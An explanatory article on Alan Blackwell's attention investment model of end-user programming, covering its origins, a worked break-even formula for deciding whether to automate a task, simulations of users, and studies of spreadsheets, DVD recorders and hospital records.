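# Alan Blackwell's attention investment model of end-user programming

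## Where the model came from and what it counts as programming

Attention investment is a model of how people decide whether to automate a task or keep doing it by hand. Alan Blackwell of the University of Cambridge developed it in the late 1990s and early 2000s, at first with Thomas Green, a researcher in the psychology of programming. It belongs to the study of end-user programming, which means writing a program, macro, formula or rule for one's own use, usually without being a professional programmer. (A macro is a stored sequence of commands that the user can replay with a single command.) The model treats concentration as something people spend, either on doing the task or on automating it. Automating the task may spare them from doing it later, but the automation may not work or may not be needed.

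Blackwell and Green (1999), in *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*, illustrate the decision whether to program with a phone call. One of them, who has a poor memory for numbers, is calling the other from an unfamiliar telephone. He stops partway through dialling and wonders whether the phone can store quick-dial codes, and whether he will often call this number from here. If he thinks he will, he postpones the call, learns how to program the codes, stores the number and goes back to writing the paper.

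Dialling by hand takes little attention, and he can estimate how much because he has done it many times. Programming the phone takes more attention today, and its value depends on things he cannot yet know, chiefly how many calls he will make. The phone also doesn't display the codes he has already stored, so he can find out what a code does only by dialling it. He might learn to program the phone and still end up looking for the number on a scrap of paper.

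### An engineer and a vocabulary

Blackwell came to the question from industry. He trained as a control engineer in New Zealand and, according to his biography on the conference site Researchr, built his first visual programming language in 1983 to control a cement batching plant in his home town of Wellington. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists work on automation systems for the rest of the 1980s, with a speciality in interfaces for industrial workers who had never used a computer. In 1995 he gave his first keynote address on programming language design, and realised afterwards that he knew nothing about the scientific reasons why one language is more usable than another. He left Hitachi, where he was designing languages for end users, and took a PhD with Green at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge. Contrary to a common belief about graphical interfaces, he found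 in his thesis work that visual metaphor was neither necessary nor sufficient for the abstract tasks that computer users meet. If pictures did not remove the difficulty, it presumably lay somewhere in the abstraction.

Green already had a vocabulary for such difficulties, the Cognitive Dimensions of Notations. A notation is the set of symbols or controls in which a user expresses something, such as lines of code, notes on a stave, or the buttons and clock display of a heating controller. Blackwell and Green (2002), in *Notational Systems*, trace the framework to a system Green saw in the 1980s, which let people who could not use their hands dictate programs in the language Pascal. The speech recognition was good enough, but the programmer had to speak the program from first line to last, and the editing commands required it to stay grammatically valid throughout. People designing something,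 however, tend to start in the middle and keep changing their minds. Usability theory at the time had no terms for these problems, so Green supplied some, including *premature commitment* for constraints on the order of doing things and *viscosity* for resistance to change.

By 2002 there were thirteen of these dimensions. Blackwell and Green meant them as a shared vocabulary for designers and deliberately kept cognitive theory out of them, which made them easy to learn. But without that theory, nobody could tell whether the list was complete or whether two of the dimensions were really the same.

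### From irony to investment

The first step towards filling that gap was a talk about abstraction, one of the dimensions. In *Ironies of Abstraction*, Green and Blackwell (1996) defined abstractions as shorthand terms that stand for a collection of instances. Their example is a circuit designer who stores a template for the symbol of an AND-gate, a basic logic component. With the template, the designer draws faster, makes every gate look the same, and can keep their attention on the circuit instead of on individual lines and curves.

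Each of those benefits has a matching difficulty. The designer must choose the templates before knowing which ones the drawing will need, and changing them later is laborious, so the time saved may go back into planning and repair. Templates that grow out of particular cases may each be excellent but fit together badly, which undoes some of the consistency. Anyone who reads the drawing later has to work out what each abstraction was for. Green and Blackwell concluded that abstractions create the same difficulties they were supposed to remove, and took their title from Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". They also suggested that spreadsheets may owe their success to how little abstraction they demand, since people frequently use them with none. This was conjecture, and they said they knew of very few empirical studies of how people create abstractions on computers.

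In 1999 Blackwell and Green put the irony more bluntly, as adding labour in order to save it. The larger change was that they now measured both the trouble and the benefit in attention, so a person could compare them, at least roughly. The 1996 talk had set different kinds of trouble against different kinds of benefit, which gave people no way to choose.

They had been teaching a short course on the Cognitive Dimensions and had found that designers needed more exact definitions. So they looked for something that underlies all the dimensions and proposed two elements: how badly an activity disrupts the user's "locus of attention" (a place on the screen, a key, a page in a desk diary), and what benefit the user expects from the disruption. On this account, viscosity is annoying because it forces the user through a long sequence of such places. A flowchart too big for the screen is annoying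 because the user must stop to find the scrollbar and judge how far to move it. A reader of *War and Peace* who loses track of who is married to whom, and stops to draw a family tree inside the cover, accepts the same sort of disruption because they expect it to help with the next thousand pages.

Several of their cases involve the chance of getting nothing back for the effort. In one, a programmer vaguely remembers having written a function before. Rewriting it will take ten minutes, while searching for the old version may take just as long and find nothing. Rewriting is the safer choice, although a manager who believes in software reuse might call it waste. In another case, a team delays a product by two weeks to make its dialogue boxes consistent, and the product never sells a copy.

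The most detailed example concerns Sue, an imaginary programmer who writes code from printed diagrams. Red arrows have a special meaning in the diagrams, but her printout is in black, so whenever she meets an arrow that might be red, she checks it on screen. She could also add page numbers to her code as comments, to help her find her place in the design. That would be a vulnerable investment, because a change in the number of diagram pages would force her to correct every comment. The framework calls the freedom to add comments secondary notation and the chain of corrections knock-on viscosity. Blackwell and Green argue that these two dimensions can be compared in terms of attention. The example shows how such a comparison would work, but not that all the dimensions reduce to attention, and they themselves called their choice of underlying characteristics "rather conjectural" and the story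 of Sue speculative.

The model's economic language came from outside psychology. In the 1990s, some writers argued that information had become so plentiful that attention was now the scarce resource. Blackwell and Green took the idea of an "attention economy" from an article in *Wired* that reported the views of Richard Lanham. Most of that writing was about companies competing for other people's attention, but Blackwell and Green asked how users spend their own. While preparing the paper, they had opened the help system in Microsoft Word and found an animated character, "smirking, jiggling". They could dismiss him with a click, but they had not got round to finding out how to get rid of him permanently.

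They thought the same reasoning might explain "software bloat", the piling up of features that few people use. The features are useful, but not enough to justify the attention they require. Many Word users, for instance, select and format each paragraph by hand instead of defining a paragraph style, which would let them change every heading at once. Formatting by hand is tedious but carries far less risk.

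Blackwell and Green noticed in 1999 that in larger groups the return on an investment often goes to someone other than the programmer who made it. Other people can also bear the loss. *The Abstract is 'an Enemy'* (Blackwell, Church and Green, 2008) describes a student information system at Cambridge whose tidy menu hierarchy made graduate students click through several menus with one visible option each.

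### Who is programming?

Blackwell set out the full model in 2002 in *First Steps in Programming*, under the name Attention Investment. He presented it as a comparison of cost, pay-off and risk in units of attention, and wrote that he was by then drawing less on the attention economy and more on cognitive science. In the first part of the paper, he discussed what programming is. Research on the psychology of programming had begun with professionals and students. Later studies of end users often took place in offices where programming had some prestige and the helpful colleague who wrote everyone's macros was a "power user". People at home have less motivation and more obstacles, and many never take a first step, so a theory of why people don't program has to include them.

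Blackwell therefore proposed that researchers regard every computer user as a potential programmer, and their tools as differing only in how usable they are for programming. Job titles had never reliably shown who was programming. Systems analysts became "analyst/programmers" in the 1980s, when new languages let them work at their own level of description, and were simply called programmers by the 1990s. Someone who writes a Word macro at home to get through a long task has no such title, but the thinking involved is no easier.

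Blackwell also proposed that almost all major applications now include programming languages. Spreadsheets, keyboard macros, configuration files, style sheets and web pages are hard to classify as programming or not, especially for a user who could get the same visible result with several of them. Even writing plain HTML, the markup for web pages, resembles programming in that a single decision has many consequences the writer does not see, because the page will look different in a narrow window or another browser.

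In everyday speech, people say they are programming a video recorder, a microwave oven or a boiler. Blackwell's remaining proposal was that researchers stop asking whether this is genuine programming and study what the experience is like.

In Blackwell's analysis, these activities all involve a loss of direct manipulation, which means acting on visible things one at a time, with an immediate result that the user can undo. Someone who drags a file into a folder can see that only that file moved, and can drag it back. Someone who writes a rule to move every file with "draft" in its name can't check its effects this way, because the rule will also act on files that are out of sight or do not exist yet. Blackwell connects this with the *frame problem* in cognitive science. To plan an action, a person needs a boundary beyond which it has no further effects, or there would be no end to the consequences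 to consider. A visible scene supplies much of that boundary, which is missing when the user writes an instruction instead.

His keyboard macro example shows how small the step into programming can be. Suppose a user is recording a macro that has to move the cursor to the end of a line, and the line on the screen has twenty characters. The user can press the right-arrow key twenty times or press the "end of line" key once, and for ordinary typing the choice hardly matters. But when the macro is replayed on a line of thirty characters, the twenty arrow presses leave the cursor ten short, and on a line of twelve they carry it too far, in many editors into the line below. The "end of line" key works on a line of any length because it specifies the destination rather than a number of moves. The user has to recognize this difference while recording, when both methods put the cursor in the same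 place.

Blackwell points out that even a user creating a macro goes through the same stages as a professional programmer. The user decides what the macro should achieve (requirements), thinks about where it will run and how those places vary (specification), chooses among the available commands (design), enters them (coding), and deals with whatever goes wrong (debugging).

The other shared feature is notation. A program has to represent behaviour that is not happening yet, and it does so by convention. A video recorder's notation is minimal, perhaps a start time and a channel. Some boiler controls, common in Central Europe, let the user define a mode of operation and then schedule it by name, without re-entering the times and temperatures for each occasion. This adds a word to the notation, which is essentially what a professional programmer does when defining a new function. Blackwell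 doubts that any medium avoids notation. He counts even speaking to a computer, or drawing it a picture of the desired result, as an impoverished kind of notation.

Blackwell's definition is wide, but it covers only instructions for a computer to interpret. This excludes a note to a house-sitter, which also specifies future behaviour in symbols but whose reader can ask what the writer meant. Without that limit, the definition would be open to the objection Blackwell makes against an earlier textbook, whose account of programming as "processing and representation" could, he says, describe almost any human mental skill. His definition puts a video timer and a payroll system in one category, which is probably too coarse for studying how people manage very large programs but seems about right for studying why people do or do not begin programming. Blackwell mentions the person who stays up late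 to press "record" by hand, unsure that the timer will work or unwilling to learn how to set it. In his account, this may be a reasonable choice given what the person has learned to expect from video recorders, whereas an older way of thinking would class them as someone who cannot program.

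## How to weigh the cost, pay-off and risk of automating a task

Blackwell frames the decision to program as an investment equation, which he gives only in words. He applies it to the small task of correcting a misspelling that occurs several times in a document. The user can read through and correct each occurrence by hand, or use search-and-replace to change them all at once.

In *SWYN*, a chapter about a tool that builds search patterns from examples, Blackwell counts even search and replace as programming. He does so because the search term is an abstraction that covers every occurrence of a string in the document, although the user usually discards this "program" after running it once.

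### The four variables

The model measures attention in attention units. Blackwell defines the unit as a nominal amount of concentration, or attentional effort added up over time, so ten minutes of half-hearted attention might use as many units as five minutes of full attention. *Cost* is the number of units needed to do the work. The model leaves out the money that software costs. *Investment* is attention a person spends in the hope of a reward. The reward can be external to the model, such as a programmer's fee, or it can be a *pay-off*, which is a reduction in future attention costs. *Risk* is the probability that no pay-off will follow, or that the person's choice will create further costs.

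In the spelling task, the cost of working by hand is the attention needed to find and retype each wrong word. The investment in search and replace is the attention needed to find the dialogue and decide exactly what to type into it, and the pay-off is the retyping it saves. The risk is that the replacement will miss some errors or introduce new ones. A search for "recieve" will not find "recieving", and replacing every "form" with "from" to fix a typing error will turn "information" into "infromation".

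In Blackwell's comparison, working by hand has a moderate cost and a fairly low pay-off, and its risk is low because the user sees each result as it happens. Programming usually has a higher cost, particularly because the user has to specify what should happen. It may save much more attention, but its risk is also higher.

### Prospecting

At the start the user doesn't know how often the misspelling occurs, so even the cost of the manual method is uncertain. They can skim a few paragraphs, or glance at the scrollbar to see how long the document is. Blackwell calls this prospecting, by analogy with digging a hole to find out whether a site is worth mining for gold. People can also prospect by thinking over what they already know, but that takes attention too, so it counts as a cost in the model.

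Deciding whether to automate a task also takes attention, so a person can spend too long on the decision. The simulated user in Blackwell's model stops deliberating once further thought has a lower expected value than acting. Without a rule like this, the user might never start.

The same reasoning applies to looking for a better method. Blackwell and Green point out that many users suspect their software has a feature for the task but don't look for it because it might not exist. Suppose the feature would save 40 units and the user puts the chance of finding it at one in four. The search is worth 10 units at most. If looking through the menus and help pages would take 15, it is rational to keep working by hand, and that choice was still rational even if a colleague later points out the feature.

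### A formula for choosing

The formula here illustrates Blackwell's model but is not his own equation. Let n be the number of times the task comes up, c the cost of doing it once by hand, and I the investment in automating it. If the automation fails, the user does the whole task by hand. Let p be the risk of failure and L the extra cost of a failure, such as undoing the damage. Let v be the cost of checking each automated result. Blackwell assumes that successful automation needs no further concentration, so v is an addition to his account.

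Doing everything by hand costs n·c. Automation that works costs I + n·v, and automation that fails costs I + L + n·c. Weighting these two outcomes by their probabilities gives the expected cost of automating:

I + (1−p)·n·v + p·(L + n·c)

Automating is the better choice when this comes to less than n·c. Subtracting p·n·c and (1−p)·n·v from both sides leaves the rule:

Automate if (1−p)·n·(c−v) > I + p·L

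The left side is the expected pay-off, and the right side is the investment plus the expected cost of failure. Dividing both sides by (1−p)·(c−v) gives the break-even number of repetitions, (I + p·L) / ((1−p)·(c−v)). A break-even point exists only if checking a result takes less attention than producing it by hand. Otherwise, no number of repetitions will recover the investment.

Suppose each manual correction takes 5 units of attention, each check takes 1, the investment is 40, and a failure takes another 20. If the risk of failure is 0.2, the break-even point is 44 divided by 3.2, or 13.75, so automating is worthwhile from 14 repetitions. If the risk is 0.5, the break-even point rises to 50 divided by 2, or 25. Most of the increase comes from the smaller chance of a pay-off, which alone would raise the break-even point to 22. The higher expected cost of failure adds the other 3.

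The table keeps c at 5, I at 40 and L at 20, and varies the risk and the checking cost.

| Risk (p) | Checking cost (v) | Break-even repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 13.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 27.5 |

With these numbers, raising the checking cost from 1 to 3 does slightly more harm than raising the risk from 0.2 to 0.5. A tool that rarely fails can still be a poor investment if the user has to check everything it produces carefully.

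Nobody can measure attention units directly, but the rule depends only on the relative sizes of c, v, I and L. Doubling all of them does not change the break-even point, so a user can estimate them in minutes or in multiples of one manual correction. Their relative sizes will differ between people. Someone who uses search and replace every day might put the investment at 5 instead of 40, which lowers the break-even point to 2.8. That person should automate the task for three misspellings, while a newcomer with the same document should correct a dozen by hand.

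*Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (2023) also restates the model in words as an inequality, in which a programmer tends to automate if the attention saved, minus the investment, exceeds the cost of the manual strategy, after allowing for risk. Taken literally, this counts the manual cost twice, because the attention saved is already the difference between working by hand and automating. That saving could never exceed the whole manual cost, so the condition would never hold. The inequality should compare either the total costs of the two strategies, or the savings with the investment and risk, as in the formula above.

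The formula also gives a value for prospecting. Suppose the first user, with an investment of 40 and a risk of 0.2, thinks the misspelling occurs either 5 times or 35 times, with equal probability. The average is 20, so without looking further they should automate, at an expected cost of 80 units. If they knew the number in advance, they would correct 5 by hand for 25 units or automate 35 for an expected 107, an average of 66 units. Knowing the number is therefore worth 14 units. A glance at the scrollbar, at 1 or 2 units, is worthwhile if it nearly settles the question, but reading the whole document to count the errors would probably take more attention than the answer is worth.

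A user can also spend attention on reducing the risk or its consequences. Saving the file before replacing anything might cost 1 unit and cut the cost of a failure from 20 to 2. At a risk of 0.5, this lowers the break-even point from 25 to 21. Blackwell and Green describe a similar choice in copying information between documents. Copying longer stretches means switching less often but raises the perceived risk of mistakes, so the user may proofread afterwards, compare totals, or accept some errors.

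The formula treats failure as all or nothing, so it often makes automating look worse than it is. If search and replace corrects 17 misspellings and misses 3, the user only has to fix those 3. But the formula understates the harm from errors that nobody notices until the document is in print, unless the estimate of L allows for them.

### Changing course while working

In Blackwell's model, the user can change methods after starting work. A user who starts by hand may realise that the job is longer than it looked and switch to programming, while one who starts writing a program may abandon it because it has come to seem too risky.

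Suppose the user expects 10 misspellings, which is below the break-even point of 13.75, and starts correcting them by hand. After 10 corrections they are only a quarter of the way through the document. About 30 probably remain, so search and replace is now the better choice, and the 50 units already spent do not affect that choice.

For the same reason, it can be right to finish a program that was not worth starting. Suppose a user with 20 repetitions to do has spent 30 of the 40 units of investment when they find that the risk is 0.5 instead of 0.2. At that risk, the full investment needs 25 repetitions to break even, so they would have worked by hand had they known at the outset. With only 10 units left to invest, the break-even point is 10 repetitions, and finishing the program takes less attention on average than going back to working by hand.

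Blackwell and Green describe other cases in which people change activity when risk and attention cost reach a threshold. For example, a person who only wants to add an item to a structure may find that they need to alter the structure itself. If the alteration is large, they need to assess its risk before they begin.

### Simulating the decision

Blackwell and his colleagues described two versions of a computer simulation of the spelling task, based on this account. In the 1999 version, by Blackwell and Green, a simulated user reads a document in a simple word processor, fixes misspellings, and can stop at any time to use search and replace. Every possible action has an estimated value, cost and risk. Large actions are made up of smaller ones. For example, reading a page involves reading a line and finding the next one. Between lines, the simulated user might make a cup of tea or check how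 much text remains.

The simulated user considers only a few actions in each cycle, because considering them uses part of a limited attention budget. Switching activities also has a cost, so the simulated user tends to continue until a natural break, such as the end of a line, when a growing concern may make it switch. Blackwell and Green's example is a reader in fading light who finally stops to fetch their glasses. Actions that reduce cost or risk have value in themselves, so the simulated user may save the file even though this corrects no spelling.

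The 1999 version draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. It gives extra weight to severe losses, even unlikely ones, and has a weaker bias towards large gains. The illustrative formula includes neither bias, but adding one against losses would raise the break-even point. With 20 repetitions and a risk of 0.2, automation saves 40 units if it works and wastes 60 if it fails, an average saving of 20. If the user counts every wasted unit double, the break-even point rises from 13.75 to 17.5 repetitions. Someone who does 15 repetitions by hand may therefore have estimated everything correctly but given extra weight to losses.

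*An agent architecture for simulation of end-users in programming-like tasks* (Staton, 2005) specifies a prototype that Staton and Blackwell worked on in the summer of 2001 and that led to the 2002 paper. Each agent is a piece of the program that represents one possible course of action. Blackwell explains that the agents compete for a single agenda and only one can be active at a time, because a person can attend to only one place at a time. Agents also break goals into steps and review the agenda, so thinking about a task must compete for attention with carrying it out.

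At first the simulated user knows nothing about the document, and the agents that gather information rank highest. One may propose looking at the next line and another at the scrollbar. Each observation changes the estimates. When the expected utility of opening the search-and-replace dialogue exceeds that of reading on, the simulated user switches strategy. In a short document this may never happen, even for someone whose past experience favours programming.

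Staton scores each agent by a balance:

balance = benefit + payoff − cost

The benefit of an action is the future effort it saves by changing the document. Correcting a word, for example, has mainly a benefit. "Payoff", which has a narrower meaning here than in Blackwell's paper, is the effort saved by what the user learns from the action (the value of prospecting). Looking at the scrollbar has only a payoff, because it leaves the document unchanged. Staton suggests using the time an action takes as a simple approximation of its effort.

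Blackwell's prototype compares averages, so it gives no extra weight to severe losses, though he suggests prospect theory as a possible improvement. It also weights future effort the same as present effort, which he calls an oversimplification. The illustrative formula makes the same assumption, so a person who cares less about next month's work than today's will need more repetitions than it predicts before automating seems worthwhile. When two agents have nearly equal balances, small changes in what the simulated user perceives can greatly change what happens next. The model therefore can't reliably predict which method a person will choose near the break-even point, where the choice matters least.

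The prototype does not model work that is good enough, because the simulated user must achieve the goal completely. Staton considers a secretary replacing the misspelt words in a very long document. If the goal is a document with no errors, the secretary might keep checking for a very long time. He suggests making the goal "to act as a secretary", so that the secretary weighs the effort of checking against the embarrassment of leaving mistakes.

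Blackwell reports that the model reproduces a range of observed user actions on this task by varying the user's previous experience, though a match on one small task is limited evidence about people.

### How estimates go wrong

The calculation depends on estimates, and the number of repetitions is often the hardest to estimate. In Blackwell and Green's example of the user who formats each paragraph by hand, defining a style means going to a separate part of the word processor and learning how it works. With 12 headings and the costs used earlier, the user falls just short of the 13.75 repetitions that would justify defining a style. But if they later change their mind twice about the font, they will have formatted headings 36 times, and a style would have been the better choice even at a risk of 0.5. The user needed to estimate how often they would change the headings, which is hard because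 people seldom plan to change their minds.

Similarly, users can misjudge the investment because an abstraction may need the later repairs that Green and Blackwell warned of. If repairs double the investment from 40 to 80 units, the break-even point at a risk of 0.2 rises from 13.75 to 26.25.

Exceptions make the risk of automating a task hard to estimate accurately. Someone who has read one page before using search and replace has seen only that page's variants of the misspelling. Later pages may contain capitalised forms, different endings, or a quotation that should keep its original spelling. Reading more would reveal some of these exceptions, but it would also use up attention that automation was supposed to save.

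Someone who stays up late to press "record" on the video recorder may doubt the timer, which Blackwell would count as risk, or may not want to learn how to set it, which he would count as cost. The illustrative formula needs adjusting here because it assumes that the user can fall back on doing the task by hand, but when the timer fails, the broadcast is over. If staying up costs 60 units, setting the timer costs 20 and missing the programme is as bad as losing 100, the timer is worth using only if its risk of failure is below 0.4.

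Someone whose last two recordings failed could easily estimate a higher risk, and should then stay up. In Blackwell's simulation, the user may never work out the steps of a method that looks very costly or risky at the start. This suggests that excessive pessimism is harder to correct than overconfidence. A person who never sets the timer gets no evidence that it works, while an overconfident user will soon miss a programme and think again.

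## How well the model predicts what people do

Researchers could find out whether pessimists really leave the timer alone by watching people use their recorders, but not by running a simulation. Blackwell reports a match between his simulation and real users, but he describes no participants, doesn't say how many people chose search and replace, and gives no measure of how close the match was. He also says that building a simulation can verify the model for small tasks. A simulation can show that the model is complete enough to run as a program, which is more than the Cognitive Dimensions could offer. But when a simulated user starts with a low estimate of the value of search and replace and then corrects everything by hand, it does so because its programmers set it up that way.

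In the same paper, Blackwell discusses Pirolli and Card's information foraging theory, which treats the search for information as a cost-benefit decision. He credits it with accounting for quantitative observations of behaviour but offers no such observations for attention investment. The evidence about real people comes from tools that designers built with the model in mind and from studies of people at home and at work.

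### Persuading people to use assertions

At the 2002 conference where Blackwell presented the model, he and Margaret Burnett also presented a three-page paper, "Applying Attention Investment to End-User Programming". Blackwell describes it as a case study of designers who used the model while building a new programming system. Such a case can show that designers get ideas from the model, but not that the model predicts what people do, because people sometimes get good ideas from a wrong model.

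Burnett's group then turned to assertions, a feature that few people want to use. An assertion is a limit that the user sets on a cell's value, such as requiring Monday's hours to be between 0 and 8. The spreadsheet flags any value outside the limit. It also uses the limits on input cells to work out limits for the cells that depend on them, and flags any conflict with the limits the user has set on those cells. In an earlier experiment by the group, end users who received ready-made assertions corrected significantly more errors than users without them. But somebody has to write the assertions, and even professional programmers are often unwilling to.

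Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003), in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, used attention investment to explain why spreadsheet users might not try assertions. Someone who wants to forecast a budget would first have to work out what assertions do. They might not see any benefit until much later, and they might waste their time or leave the spreadsheet in a state that is hard to recover from. Wilson and colleagues concluded that a design has to make the benefits clear from the start. The rest of their reasoning came from research on curiosity, particularly the idea that people who notice a gap in their knowledge want to close it.

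They called their strategy "surprise-explain-reward" and built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet. Forms/3 already had a "Help Me Test" button, which tries out input values to find a useful test. They made the button also put a guessed assertion on each cell, based on the values it had tried. The guesses were usually bad, by design, because a worse guess is more surprising. For Monday's hours, the guess might be "-1 to 0". A puzzled user could hold the mouse over it and read a short explanation, which suggested fixing the range to protect the cell against bad values. If the user changed the range to "0 to 8" while the cell still held −1, a red circle immediately appeared around the −1.

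Sixteen business students tested and corrected two spreadsheets. The researchers explained the testing tools but never mentioned assertions. Fifteen students entered at least one assertion, and 14 used them in both tasks. They entered 279 in total, 95% of which were identical to assertions devised for the earlier experiment. In the first task, the students made 74% of their assertions by editing a guess. In the second, this fell to 33%, although they entered no fewer assertions overall. The average time before the first assertion dropped from 13 minutes 26 seconds to 3 minutes 40 seconds.

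The students did benefit from their effort. They fixed an error after 46% of the red circles around bad values and 56% of those around conflicting assertions. One participant found the assertions "reassuring" because they seemed to help with accuracy, and another used them to keep Help Me Test within sensible limits.

These results fit the attention investment model. By the second task, the students had already made the effort to learn about assertions and had seen some of the benefit. But they might also have started sooner because they were more used to the spreadsheet or suspected what the researchers were interested in. All sixteen used the same version, so there was no comparison group without the surprises or the explanations. The spreadsheet's guesses also showed the students how to write an assertion, which reduced the effort required. Even if the design caused the students to enter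 assertions, the results can't separate the effect of reduced effort from that of clearer benefits or curiosity. The researchers had also asked the students to look for errors, whereas someone forecasting a budget has other things to do.

The experiment therefore tests a design that the model partly inspired. It could have tested the model itself with a small change, which was to give half the students explanations of what to do without the reason for doing it. If those students had entered as many assertions as the other half, then following the model's main advice, to make the benefits clear, would have made no difference.

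### Recording a television programme

Blackwell's studies of users took place largely around the home. In *The fuzzy felt ethnography*, Rode, Toye and Blackwell (2004) studied which appliances people in nine households chose to program. They separated appliances that people program to act in the future from those that let people create macros for repeated tasks. *Gender in Domestic Programming* (Blackwell, 2006) says the study showed that ordinary households own many programmable appliances, and that men and women both program them, though a particular appliance may belong to one or the other. This supports his broad view of who counts as a programmer, but doesn't show how people decide whether programming is worth the trouble.

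The same three researchers studied the decision more directly in an experiment with 12 women and 12 men. They asked each participant to program a recording on a new DVD recorder with only the manuals to help, and interviewed them before and after. Blackwell expected self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task, to affect the estimates in the model. People with low self-efficacy would overestimate the attention an unfamiliar method requires and underestimate their chance of success.

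The women were less confident beforehand and predicted that the task would take longer. It did take them longer, 9 minutes on average against 4 for the men, but they succeeded just as often. Afterwards the men's confidence had risen and the women's had fallen. The men estimated that they had spent 5 minutes on average, and the women estimated 20.

Blackwell expects anyone who overestimates the work in this way to avoid it in future. The illustrative formula shows how much difference this could make. If recording a programme by hand takes 3 minutes of attention, and risk and checking are ignored, an investment of 9 minutes saves as much attention as it takes after three recordings, but an investment of 20 minutes does so only at the seventh. A woman with five programmes to record would therefore save attention by using the timer if it took 9 minutes, but could reasonably conclude that she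 wouldn't if she expected it to take 20. Blackwell's prediction about later behaviour is definite, but he reports no follow-up to test it.

The women may also have been right. The attention unit measures concentration, not elapsed time, and nine anxious minutes with an unfamiliar manual may use as much attention as twenty ordinary ones. If so, their answers were a better guide than the clock to how much attention the task took. Blackwell goes too far in concluding that differences in self-efficacy lead to differences in competence, since the women were slower but just as many of them got the recorder to work.

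Blackwell, Rode and Toye published the project's final findings in "How do we program the home?" (2009). *Personality and Intrinsic Motivational Factors in End-User Programming* (Aghaee, Blackwell and colleagues, 2015) cites that paper for the general claim that people with low self-efficacy see higher costs and risks, and so are unlikely to start programming that would benefit them. The DVD experiment supports the claim that they see higher costs and risks, but testing whether this keeps them from starting would need a study in which people could choose not to program the recorder.

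### Spreadsheets and a hospital ward

People do have that freedom with spreadsheet features. For *How do people learn to use spreadsheets?*, Sarkar and Gordon (2018) interviewed seven people at their workplaces, ranging from someone who used only occasional formulas to someone who developed add-ins. They divided adopting a feature into discovering it, learning enough to use it, and being motivated enough to invest attention in it.

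One accountant's reason for avoiding macros resembled Blackwell's argument. Automation takes a lot of effort at the start, and "if the world changes an inch, you can negate any investment". Many of this accountant's colleagues never automated anything beyond formulas. A modeller of energy demand did the opposite, trying to solve a slightly more general problem than the one set. The first answer took longer, but the next was quicker when somebody changed the question. Both were thinking about change, but presumably the accountant expected changes that would break a macro and the modeller expected ones that a general solution could handle.

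People gave these reasons afterwards, and Sarkar and Gordon already had Blackwell's model in mind when they interpreted them. Seven interviews can show that some people reason like this about macros, but not how often this reasoning determines what they do.

The interviews also show that people must know a feature exists before they can weigh the effort of using it. The energy modeller discovered SUMIFS, a function that adds up only the cells meeting certain conditions, probably by coming across it in a spreadsheet. Another accountant had learned Excel as a temporary worker, by watching colleagues and without caring about the job, and later found the skill useful for personal taxes and for starting a theatre company. That person had put in the effort to learn years before seeing these benefits. To predict who will automate a task, it may be as important to know what their colleagues use as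 how they judge the effort involved.

A spreadsheet user can also hand a difficult task to a more expert colleague, but the original model describes one person weighing their own attention. Blackwell's *Publications* lists a 2025 paper with Sophie Claxton that describes a joint utility model of attention investment, for cases such as a young relative writing scripts to help an older person use online services.

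In *A logical mind, not a programming mind*, Blackwell and Morrison (2010) followed one such expert over a much longer period. C., as they call her, managed the electronic patient records of a hospital's intensive care unit, and her colleagues brought her their requests for changes. She had no training as a programmer. She deliberately looked for small changes to make in unfamiliar parts of the system, to find out what else it might do for the unit. In the model's terms, this is prospecting with a distant pay-off in mind. But she avoided other parts altogether. She considered the database the supplier's business and did not want to learn how it worked.

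Blackwell and Morrison conclude that the model's factors must be considered separately for different areas of the system. C. was a confident experimenter in some areas but not in others, so a single score for her self-efficacy would have predicted little. A researcher would need to know the cost and risk she saw in each area.

### Fitting the estimates to the choice

Nobody can check the model's estimates against a measurement, so each additional estimate makes it easier to explain any choice with the model. If C. customises a report, researchers can say she expected a pay-off, and if she leaves it alone, they can say she thought it too risky or too much work. Blackwell has the same freedom in the simulation, since he can vary the simulated user's past. Explaining a choice by a person's experience is kinder than saying that some people are incapable of programming, and probably often more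 accurate. But if researchers may supply whatever past fits the choice, no choice could show that the model is wrong.

One remedy is to ask people for their estimates before they choose. The DVD experiment shows that this can be done, since participants predicted how long they would take and whether they would succeed before they began. People can give estimates without thinking in attention units, for example by saying whether a macro would take as much concentration as five manual corrections or as fifty.

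Researchers can also test the model without the estimates by changing the task and observing how people's choices change. If one group has 5 misspellings to correct and another has 50, the model implies that more of the second group will use search and replace, whatever the size of an attention unit. The model could fail this test, but the test is an easy one because almost any theory that assumes people behave sensibly would pass it.

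### Programming for pleasure

Some people program because they like it. The energy modeller told Sarkar and Gordon that a dull job became more interesting when there was something to learn, and Sarkar and Gordon suggest that people with certain personalities may apply new features even without a direct benefit. Blackwell describes a related finding from a spreadsheet experiment by Laura Beckwith and colleagues. Women who tinkered more were more likely to learn, but men tinkered more than women and tended to do worse the more they tinkered. If the men were investing attention, they got a poor return, unless they valued the tinkering itself.

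Blackwell's definition of investment allows for pleasure, which could count as an external reward, like a programmer's fee, and be added to the expected pay-off. In the earlier case of 10 misspellings, with a risk of 0.2 and a checking cost of 1, the expected pay-off from search and replace is 32 units, and the investment plus the expected cost of failure is 44. The user should work by hand unless setting up the replacement is enjoyable enough to be worth more than 12 units. Adding this term is reasonable, but without a separate measure of enjoyment, it is another number that a researcher can adjust afterwards to make the model match what people did.

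Aghaee and colleagues treated attention investment as an account of extrinsic motivation, the benefit that a person sees in the result, and offered a way to measure intrinsic motivation separately. They proposed three kinds of intrinsic motivation: bricoleurism (pleasure in tinkering and fixing), technophilia (curiosity about new technology) and artistry. They studied a large set of Facebook users who had taken a personality test to find which traits went with liking pages about topics such as woodworking, Linux or sculpting. They used the results to predict what other people would find motivating.

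Researchers tested the predictions by paying 100 people online $2.50 each to complete a personality questionnaire and create a rule in IFTTT, a service that links web services with rules of the form "if this, then that". They kept the 90 participants who had answered carefully. They then repeated the study with a different questionnaire and kept 74 of 94 participants. In both studies, people with a high predicted score for one kind of motivation reported more of it than people with a low score. Among the high scorers, reported motivation also correlated moderately (0.46 to 0.64) with how motivating they had found the task.

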